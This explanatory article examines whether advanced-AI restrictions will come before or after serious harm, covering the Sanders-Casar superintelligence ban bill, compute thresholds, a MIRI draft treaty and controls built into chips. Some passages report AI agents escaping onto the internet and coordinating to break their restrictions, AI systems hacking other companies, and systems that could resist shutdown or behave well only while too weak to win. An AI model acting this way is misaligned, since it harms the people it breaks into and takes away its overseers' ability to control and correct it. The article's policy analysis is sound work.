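# Will restrictions on advanced AI come before or after serious harm? Chip controls, bans and the record of other technologies

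## What it means for a rule to come early or late

Congress has so far done little to restrict the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, but in 2026 a long-running argument about when governments should or will act became a dispute over bills. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive ability across most fields. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders,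 Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. About two weeks later PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), an opinion article that draws on Axios reporting, described company executives who think regulation has no chance of passing now and who want to shape the laws Congress will turn to after a first catastrophic event.

Sanders and Casar argue for what Congress should do, while the executives say what they expect it to do, so their claims do not quite contradict one another. Distinguishing and testing them requires a few terms.

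### Frontier AI and the chips it runs on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that build them. A system at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable now, so anyone drafting a law has to use some other measure to define which systems it covers.

The usual measure is compute, the number of operations used to train or run an AI system. To train a system, a developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, has the system predict pieces of text or other data, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. Each repetition requires additions and multiplications, and training compute is their total. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a legal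 rule applies. One bill before the US Senate sets the threshold at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

The debate keeps returning to chips because training at this scale takes so many of them. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 20,000 such chips working together would need about two months. Anyone who wants to train at this scale therefore has to obtain thousands of specialised AI chips, which carry out many multiplications at once, and house, power and cool them in a data centre.

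Officials can count chips, stop them at a border or inspect them in a building. They can't do this with software, which anyone can copy in seconds. The supply chain also depends on few companies. Nvidia and a handful of others design the leading AI chips, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A government that can influence these companies can influence nearly everyone who trains frontier AI. One way to do so is through a chip-level control, a function in an AI chip, its firmware (the built-in software that operates the hardware) or its server that reports or limits where or how people use the chip. Location verification, for example, checks where a chip is, which can be done by timing its signed replies to servers at known places.

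Chip controls are much less effective on systems that a developer has already released for anyone to download, because running a finished system takes far less hardware than training one. PJ Media argues that shutting down the leading companies would achieve little, partly because such systems have spread.

Lawmakers can also restrict data centres. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. This is a pause, a temporary ban that ends when stated conditions are met. A prohibition is a legal ban on building or deploying a kind of system, with no expiry date. The Sanders-Casar bill contains both a prohibition on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI.

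### Three lags on one timeline

A binding rule is early if a government adopts it before the harm it addresses has occurred at scale, and late if the government adopts it after. Whether a rule is late is separate from how long it takes, which can be divided into three lags. The recognition lag is the time from the first credible warning or harm to official acceptance that there is a problem. The decision lag runs from that acceptance to a binding rule. The implementation lag runs from the adoption of the rule until it has an effect in practice.

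Suppose a doctor publishes good evidence that a new industrial solvent destroys the liver. Little happens for a generation, and then a leak at a factory kills 300 people.

| Date | Event | Time since the first warning | Time since the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | The doctor publishes the evidence | 0 | |
| June 2014 | The leak kills 300 people | 26 years 3 months | 0 |
| September 2014 | The health ministry accepts that the solvent is dangerous | 26 years 6 months | 3 months |
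| February 2015 | Parliament bans the solvent | 26 years 11 months | 8 months |
| January 2017 | Factories have stopped using it | 28 years 10 months | 2 years 7 months |

A minister could truthfully say that parliament acted within eight months of the disaster, and the doctor could truthfully say that the same statute took almost 27 years from the first warning. The two accounts differ only in the recognition lag, which is three months if counted from the disaster and 26 and a half years if counted from the warning. On either account, the decision lag was five months and the implementation lag 23 months. Anyone who cites a law as proof that governments respond quickly or slowly should therefore give the starting date.

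Choosing that date relies on hindsight, without which we couldn't identify the 1988 article as the first credible warning. The ministry may have received forty other articles that year about forty other chemicals, and most of them may have been mistaken. If it had banned all forty-one chemicals, it would have saved the 300 but also produced a series of false alarms, meaning restrictions adopted against dangers that later evidence shows were absent or trivial.

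An early rule can also take effect too late to help. If parliament had banned the solvent in January 2013, with the same 23 months to implementation, the ban would count as early, but factories would have kept using the solvent until December 2014, six months after the leak. This problem applies to some extent to chips, because a law that requires a new function in every new AI chip does not immediately change the chips already in data centres.

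### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave what has become the standard explanation of why it is hard to act on the first warning. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. In his words, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know the effects, change has become expensive and slow.

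Controlling a technology early is difficult because little is known about its effects, and controlling it later is difficult mostly because of how people have responded to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the argument: people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he used such cases to identify long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as marks of a technology that is hard to correct.

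Data centres for AI fit that description fairly well. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article of October 2026, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. It argues that such commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause. PJ Media, which wants AI development to go ahead, argues that a full stop is impractical because more than a trillion dollars has been invested. If both are right about the money, AI is in a worse position than the textbook dilemma describes, because investment has already entrenched the technology while the effects of the particular system that Sanders and Casar want to ban are still conjecture.

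Genus and Stirling think that reading the dilemma as a reason to give up leaves out most of what Collingridge wrote. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could cheaply reverse. He advised them to keep several technical options open, to favour options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost, and to choose technologies in which people can find and fix mistakes quickly. He also thought that past decisions of a similar kind can teach people how to avoid big mistakes even before anyone knows how a new technology will behave. This is the main reason for looking at solvents, reactors or aircraft in an argument about AI.

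His advice does not settle that argument, though. Supporters of a ban can argue that Congress could later repeal it, while extinction would be permanent. Opponents can argue that a ban closes off options, and that a new federal department with its own staff and budget may become as entrenched as any industry.

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law to move more slowly than technology. This seems to differ from the Collingridge dilemma, although Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of it. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the first half of the dilemma because it would not know what to forbid.

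Part of the pacing problem is that legislators often write statutes for the world as it is at the time. In 1958 Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare. Soon afterwards the evidence suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contained traces of potential carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the clause until 1996. This case is a challenge for anyone who favours early rules, because a strict precautionary law stayed in force for decades after it had lost its scientific basis. A compute threshold could become outdated in the same way, because developers keep finding methods that achieve the same performance with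 less compute.

The other part is how fast institutions act. Legislatures handle few subjects in a session and may leave one alone for decades. They tend to return to it in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Agencies have to do more and more analysis before issuing a rule, partly so that it survives a court challenge. Courts then judge facts that are years old. When the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier, it remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

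Pace alone does not explain the delay in regulating AI, however. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described an industry urgently warning of potential harm and a president and Congress in no hurry to act. Faster procedures would help a legislature that cannot keep up, but not one that has heard the warning and declines to act.

### Four kinds of event

People on all sides say that governments act only once "something happens". A good deal turns on what.

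A forecast of harm is an argument or calculation, made before anything has gone wrong, that harm will come. One example is the researcher Jacob Coxon's claim in September 2026 that AI would destroy humanity within the next decade. In a near miss, something goes wrong, but luck or safeguards keep the damage slight. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 released some radioactive gas and iodine, but AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped technology policy, rates the harm as too small to measure. A limited harm has real victims or causes real damage, but on a scale that can be repaired and compensated, as when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989.

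A catastrophe exceeds those bounds. AI Impacts uses the word for events that kill most of the people they affect or leave a large area uninhabitable, and applies it to the area around Chernobyl. Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that no one could pay for a catastrophe to humanity. Whether a rule comes early or late therefore matters more for AI than for oil tankers, because a legislature can still pass a rule after an oil spill but might not exist after such a catastrophe.

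A single event can belong to two of these kinds, depending on the danger in question. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in July 2026 and coordinated to break the restrictions on them, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also refers to AI systems that hacked into other companies' computers. That is a limited harm if the danger is computer intrusion, but at most a near miss if the danger is a loss of human control over AI. A law against AI hacking passed afterward would arguably be late, while a ban on superintelligence passed the same day would be early.

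A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable to the public or to governments. It can be a near miss or a limited harm. AI Impacts quotes a stricter definition, under which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe. Someone who predicts that AI regulation will follow "a warning shot" may therefore mean anything from a brief embarrassment for one company to millions of deaths.

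There are three main positions in the dispute, and a person can hold more than one because one is a prediction and the other two are advice. Advocates of early restriction want governments to prohibit superintelligence, or to build controls into AI chips, before an irreversible catastrophe. Those who expect late rules predict that no significant restriction will pass until a disaster forces it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that one AI chief executive considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best-case scenario for that reason. Those who would wait for evidence want governments to hold back until they can observe the harm, because a rule against a danger that proves imaginary has drawbacks of its own and may stay in force for decades after the mistake is discovered.

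## The case for banning superintelligence before it exists

The argument for a ban in advance rests on the thought that some mistakes leave nobody in a position to correct them. In steps:

1. A superintelligence that humans could not control could do harm that nobody could undo.
2. So people cannot learn to build one safely by trial and error, because the first serious error might be the last.
3. Nobody can yet show, before building such a system, that it would be safe.
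4. Therefore a ban has to be in force before anyone builds the first one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, defend every step of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, but the argument holds even if catastrophe is much less likely. The Los Angeles Times quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill but seem to differ about the odds. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, calls an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome.

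### How well the premises hold up

Yudkowsky and Soares base the first premise on how developers make these systems. Nobody writes a goal into the program, and a system trained to score well may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with high scores. They compare this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. A system with slightly wrong aims and more ability than its makers would have uses for energy and materials that people also need, even if it hated no one.

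Critics can argue that training may instil roughly the right aims, that a very capable system may have no lasting aims, and that intelligence may not be enough to overpower billions of people who control the power stations. These objections make disaster less likely but don't rule it out, so they don't refute the premise, which is only that disaster could happen. But if a bare possibility justified a ban, it would also justify banning a good deal of physics and biology. For a ban to be justified, the probability of disaster must be higher than sensible people would accept, and there is no agreed method for estimating it.

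The second premise is the most distinctive. Engineers normally learn from failures such as collapsed bridges and exploded rockets. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for as long as they like but can't reach after launch. In their analogy, the launch is the moment when an AI system becomes able to overpower its makers, so all earlier tests are on systems that can't yet do so.

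As stated, this is too strong, because people do learn from weaker systems. For example, developers can study the 2026 break-ins by AI systems that the bill's own sponsors cite. Yudkowsky and Soares need the narrower claim that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over to stronger ones. Their reason is that a system too weak to win a conflict with humans has grounds to behave well regardless of what it would do if it were stronger, so good behaviour now is poor evidence about later. But by this reasoning, no amount of good behaviour could count against their claim. They may still be right, but this explains why people who want to go by evidence find the claim unsatisfying.

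The third premise has the widest support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, made it the centre of its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also describes Bannon as an ally of Sanders against data centres. The signatories want a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They call it a prohibition, but these two conditions make it a pause in the sense used here.

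Opponents may find the first condition unfair. Scientists could hardly reach a consensus on the safety of a machine that nobody has built, so the pause might never end. Supporters can accept that because they think the people who want to impose the risk should have to prove the machine is safe before anyone builds it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Developers do not know exactly what a training run will produce, so a company could break a law against superintelligence by accident, and officials would find out afterwards, which is too late if the premises are true. Anyone who accepts the premises therefore has to ban some systems well short of superintelligence as a safety margin. The main proposals differ in how wide they make that margin.

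### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. As a safety margin, the bill would pause what they call advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations.

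The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, and forbids using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

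The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to find that advanced AI is safe, so the bill's pause would be much easier to lift than the one in the 2025 Statement. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who favoured light rules.

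After the pause, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, as well as federal approval before deploying a system. The department would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise their removal. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. If someone did build a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction, according to the sponsors' release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That last power fits awkwardly with the case for the bill, since officials could destroy a superintelligence only if it were still under human control.

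Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets tied to a violation.

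Abroad, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The bill would not bind other countries.

The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in the autumn of 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Before the November midterm elections, Sanders and Casar said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back both chambers. Even then, Trump could veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

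### A draft treaty and a British bill

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a much stricter design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations, since a developer could otherwise keep improving a finished system.

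| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it would bind | People and companies under US law | Member states, led by the United States and China |
| Limit on training | Pause at 10^25 operations or more | Ban above 10^24, monitoring from 10^22 |
| Chips | Export controls as a tool of foreign policy | Monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent |
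| When the limits end | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules; the ban on superintelligence has no end date | When development can go ahead without catastrophic risk |
| Status | In committee in autumn 2026 | Researchers' proposal |

Sixteen chips is very few compared with the tens of thousands in a large data centre, but the number makes sense given the training limit. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10^24, so anyone who wanted to exceed the limit in secret sooner would need a larger cluster. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower number in their book, where they say nobody should hold more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

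Most of the treaty concerns verification, because its drafters assume the parties do not trust one another. Members would track AI chips, confirm what they were being used for, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think this would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they concede the political will does not yet exist.

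The British MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government finds time for them in Parliament. A British ban would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and have far less effect on companies that train their systems in the United States or China.

### Defining something nobody has built

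A ban on superintelligence before it exists has to define it without an example, and Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, changed their definition during September. Their 3 September summary covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, the standard was a system that "exceeds" humans across "most domains". The Future of Life Institute had set a higher threshold in 2025, describing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

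The first wording might have outlawed products already on sale, because a system that equals people at coding, translation, mathematics and legal research arguably matches them across a broad range of domains. The second is narrower but leaves open which humans count. Some existing systems may well beat an average adult at most written tasks, but beating the best specialist in each field is a different test. A company would want to know which test applied before it risked dissolution. It would also want to know how to count domains, since medicine could be one domain or many.

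The second part of the definition raises another problem because nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer that ability from indirect signs. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary names one, a system's ability to change its own functions. Such signs are easier to observe, but they could lead officials to overestimate or underestimate what a system can do.

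American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and defendants facing 20 years in prison would certainly argue that this one is. Supporters can fairly reply that the ban states the law's purpose, and that courts would seldom have to apply its definition of superintelligence because the law would mostly be enforced through its computing threshold. Long before a company built a system that might meet the definition, it would have crossed 10^25 operations, which can be calculated, and would need a charter and an approval.

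Common Dreams reports that Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If agencies comply, the government will call the whole field by the term that the bill uses for the technology it would ban.

### How a compute threshold wears out

If the pause depends on the threshold, it matters how long the threshold lasts. At first it would cover many models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, and there are surely more now. The pause would therefore cover the main new models of every leading developer from its first day. People could keep using the chatbots they have, though Tom's Guide expects it could slow the release of more powerful ones.

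Over time, as training methods improve, the threshold lets more through. Suppose that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of *a* each year. A system that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26/*a*^*t* after *t* years, and this equals 10^25 when *a*^*t* = 10, so

*t* = ln 10 / ln *a*.

At *a* = 3 that is about 2.1 years, and at *a* = 6 about 1.3 years.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.8 and *t* about 2.2 years. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years for *t*. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that *a* was about 4, which makes *t* about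 1.7 years.

Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If that holds, a strict compute threshold would lose its effect more slowly than the headline figures imply, because it would confine developers to the scale at which new methods help least.

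How long a ban's compute threshold would work depends on how much compute a superintelligence would take, which nobody knows. Suppose it would take 10^28 operations with today's methods. At *a* = 3, someone could build one below the 10^25 line after about 6.3 years, and at *a* = 6 after about 3.9. The MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^24 would extend these periods to about 8.4 and 5.1 years. A tenfold stricter threshold would therefore add perhaps one or two years, while shutting down a great deal more ordinary work. This is why the MIRI draft would also restrict research, to lower *a* itself. That would prolong the threshold's usefulness far more, but it requires governments to police ideas as well as hardware.

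A statute can allow its compute threshold to be updated. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill meant mainly to collect evidence for later regulation, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but lets the responsible secretary propose a new definition by rule. This would help with the slow erosion of a fixed threshold. It would do less about systems that gain much of their ability after training, for instance by using more compute on each answer, because a limit on training compute does not count those operations.

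### Lost benefits and rivals who carry on

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and make everyone richer, and a ban would delay or prevent that. Proponents of a ban reply that most near-term benefits come from systems they would not restrict. The 2025 Statement opens by acknowledging that AI tools may greatly improve health and prosperity, and the MIRI draft would keep current applications available. Proponents also think a safe superintelligence would still deliver its benefits if it were built thirty years late, while a dangerous one would permanently rule them out.

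The second reply holds for humanity as a whole, but not for a person who dies in the meantime of a disease that the delayed system would have cured. The first reply is also a weaker defense of the actual bill than of the idea behind it, because a pause at 10^25 would delay the next generation of ordinary models too. The harm from that delay would depend largely on how quickly the new department wrote its rules.

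The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If the United States stopped, Chinese developers might continue, and so might companies that moved abroad. The world would then face the same danger with less American influence over it. The Trump administration stresses this kind of competition, and Tom's Guide expects the international clauses to be among the bill's biggest challenges.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, China has as much reason as the United States to prevent one, and a government that understood this would want a treaty for its own protection. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on governments sharing their confidence that superintelligence would be fatal. A leader who put the risk at 5 percent and expected the winner to dominate the century might well decide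 to race, and might suspect that the other side had made the same calculation.

Companies are in a similar position. According to MeriTalk, Sanders' office cites statements from major AI companies that they would pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or outpaced their safeguards. A company that paused alone would lose ground to those that did not. A domestic law would remove that risk among American firms by binding them all at once. Only an agreement could do the same between countries, and each party would want to know that the others were not training a forbidden system at an undeclared site. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are and how their owners use them.

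## The case for building controls into chips in advance

A frightened legislature can pass a law in weeks, but it can't add a function to chips already running in a data centre abroad. Suppose that in 2030 an AI system does serious damage, and within a month the leading governments agree that nobody may train a larger one until they understand what happened. If they wanted to use the chips to check who was complying, they would depend on the functions manufacturers had built into chips sold from 2027 to 2029. If there were none, governments would have to wait for new chips to replace the old ones, and would lack the control in the years right after the harm, when they most wanted it.

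Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still accept this argument, because a control can sit unused in a chip for years. But the argument does assume that an unused control has few drawbacks and that governments would have no good substitute for it. The second assumption is only partly true. Officials could cut the power to a large data centre or send in inspectors, and a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. By waiting, they would mostly lose the ability to check chips they cannot visit, such as those in other countries or held by smugglers.

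### Berglas's proposal to restrict hardware

Between 2009 and 2012 the computer scientist Anthony Berglas circulated drafts of his essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, in which he proposed outlawing the production of more powerful computers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, cited him as an informal precedent in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). Branwen wrote that a body such as the UN Security Council could try to slow progress in hardware by withholding research subsidies, regulating the research, or opposing it with penalties ranging from fines to military action.

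Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals of this kind in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). Berglas told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise stop people from creating AI with human-like general abilities.

A limit on all computers would have affected offices, hospitals and games consoles. Today's proposals are much narrower because frontier training now depends on specialised chips from a few companies. They would also mostly leave the chips' speed unchanged and add a way to check or limit their use. Hardware control is therefore more practical than it was when Berglas gave up on it, except in countries that can make their own chips.

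### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is the most mature of these controls. A modern AI chip holds a secret key, a long number that is never supposed to leave the chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a scheme that relies on "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the landmark measures how long the reply took to arrive. If each message contains a fresh random number, nobody can prepare the replies in advance.

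Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km of the landmark. For a delay *t* and the speed of light *c*, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct*/2.

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Malaysia, and the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so a signal would take nearly 13 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light. A reply after 5 milliseconds would therefore rule out a data centre in China.

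In practice, signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the equipment needs time to respond. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds is therefore probably within 500 km. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, and an owner can slow a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. So a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a poor connection.

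With several landmarks, officials can narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but checking a data centre in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, would require nearby landmarks. Satellite positioning can't replace this method because its signals are too weak to pass through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

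Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million, according to estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reported by Transformer. IAPS also estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For comparison, the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months.

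Nobody has yet shown that the location check would withstand an owner with a government's resources. It fails if someone steals a chip's secret key or tampers with a landmark, and an owner can also take a chip off the network. If a chip stops responding, officials know that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone, so somebody still has to visit the buyer. Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip, since a customer in another country can rent it over the internet.

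### Reporting what a chip does

A usage report is based on measurements such as how much power a chip draws, how busy it is and how much data it exchanges with neighbouring chips. Ideally, the chip itself signs the report. An inspector might use these reports to tell whether thousands of chips had spent weeks on one training run. Governments would need something like this to enforce a limit on training, including the one in the MIRI draft treaty.

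Nvidia already offers part of this technology to customers who want to monitor their own equipment. Its free Fleet Intelligence service tracks the health and integrity of large groups of GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers install a small program on their servers. The program reads measurements without changing anything and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, it can also obtain cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

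Those features help an owner who wants accurate readings. Catching an owner who wants to deceive an inspector is much harder, because someone who controls the server can withhold data and may be able to disguise one kind of work as another. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training and that the developer keep a record of the whole run. An inspector could later check that the fingerprints matched the record and that the record accounted for the chips' time. Shavit designed the scheme to keep models and data confidential, but it remains a research proposal.

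### Licences that expire

A chip could also be made to stop working unless someone renewed its permission. The licensing authority would sign a small file permitting a particular chip to perform a certain number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count its operations and slow down or stop when it reached the limit. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security, described a firmware version of this in 2024. The chip would not need to be online, because its owner could deliver the file by other means.

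A licence requirement would be a much stronger control than a location check, because a smuggler can ignore requests for a chip's location, but a chip with no licence is not worth much. Governments could also impose a pause quickly by having the authority stop issuing licences. The pause would take hold as existing licences ran out.

The component technologies for building controls into chips exist. Intel, for instance, has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But no major maker of AI chips is known to require renewable licences for ordinary use. Nvidia says its chips contain no "kill switches" and that such switches are a bad idea.

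In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to slow down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 outsiders had bypassed the limit completely. Anyone designing a limit for AI chips would have to expect more determined attacks, because those chips are worth far more. Engineers are still working out how to make a counter that an owner with physical possession of the chip can't reset. Governments would also have to decide who holds the signing key, since anyone who stole it could unlock every chip.

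### Limits on linking chips

A last group of controls would limit the connections between chips. Each chip would carry a list of chips with which it could exchange data at full speed, and its links to all others would be slow. Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, call this a fixed set. Chips in a frontier training run constantly share results, so the slow links would prevent a buyer from combining many small purchases into one large training cluster. A set of 256 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. It would still be useful for running finished models.

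Nvidia has already sold chips with a cruder built-in limit. The export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 defined restricted chips partly by the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800, a version of its A100 chip for China with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Buyers could still train large models on it, and a year later the government dropped link speed from its definition.

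A fixed set of chips would be harder to design than a slower chip, because each chip would have to identify the chips it may connect to and reject all others, even after repairs and upgrades. Developers are also finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which would weaken such a limit much as better training methods weaken a compute threshold.

### How long it takes to cover the world's chips

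Manufacturers can introduce a control fairly quickly if it needs only new firmware, as a simple location check does. The key for location checks is already inside Nvidia's processors, according to Petrie, and IAPS thinks a rollout could take as little as six months. A control that needs new circuits takes longer, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. A licence counter or fixed set that could withstand a determined owner probably needs new circuits.

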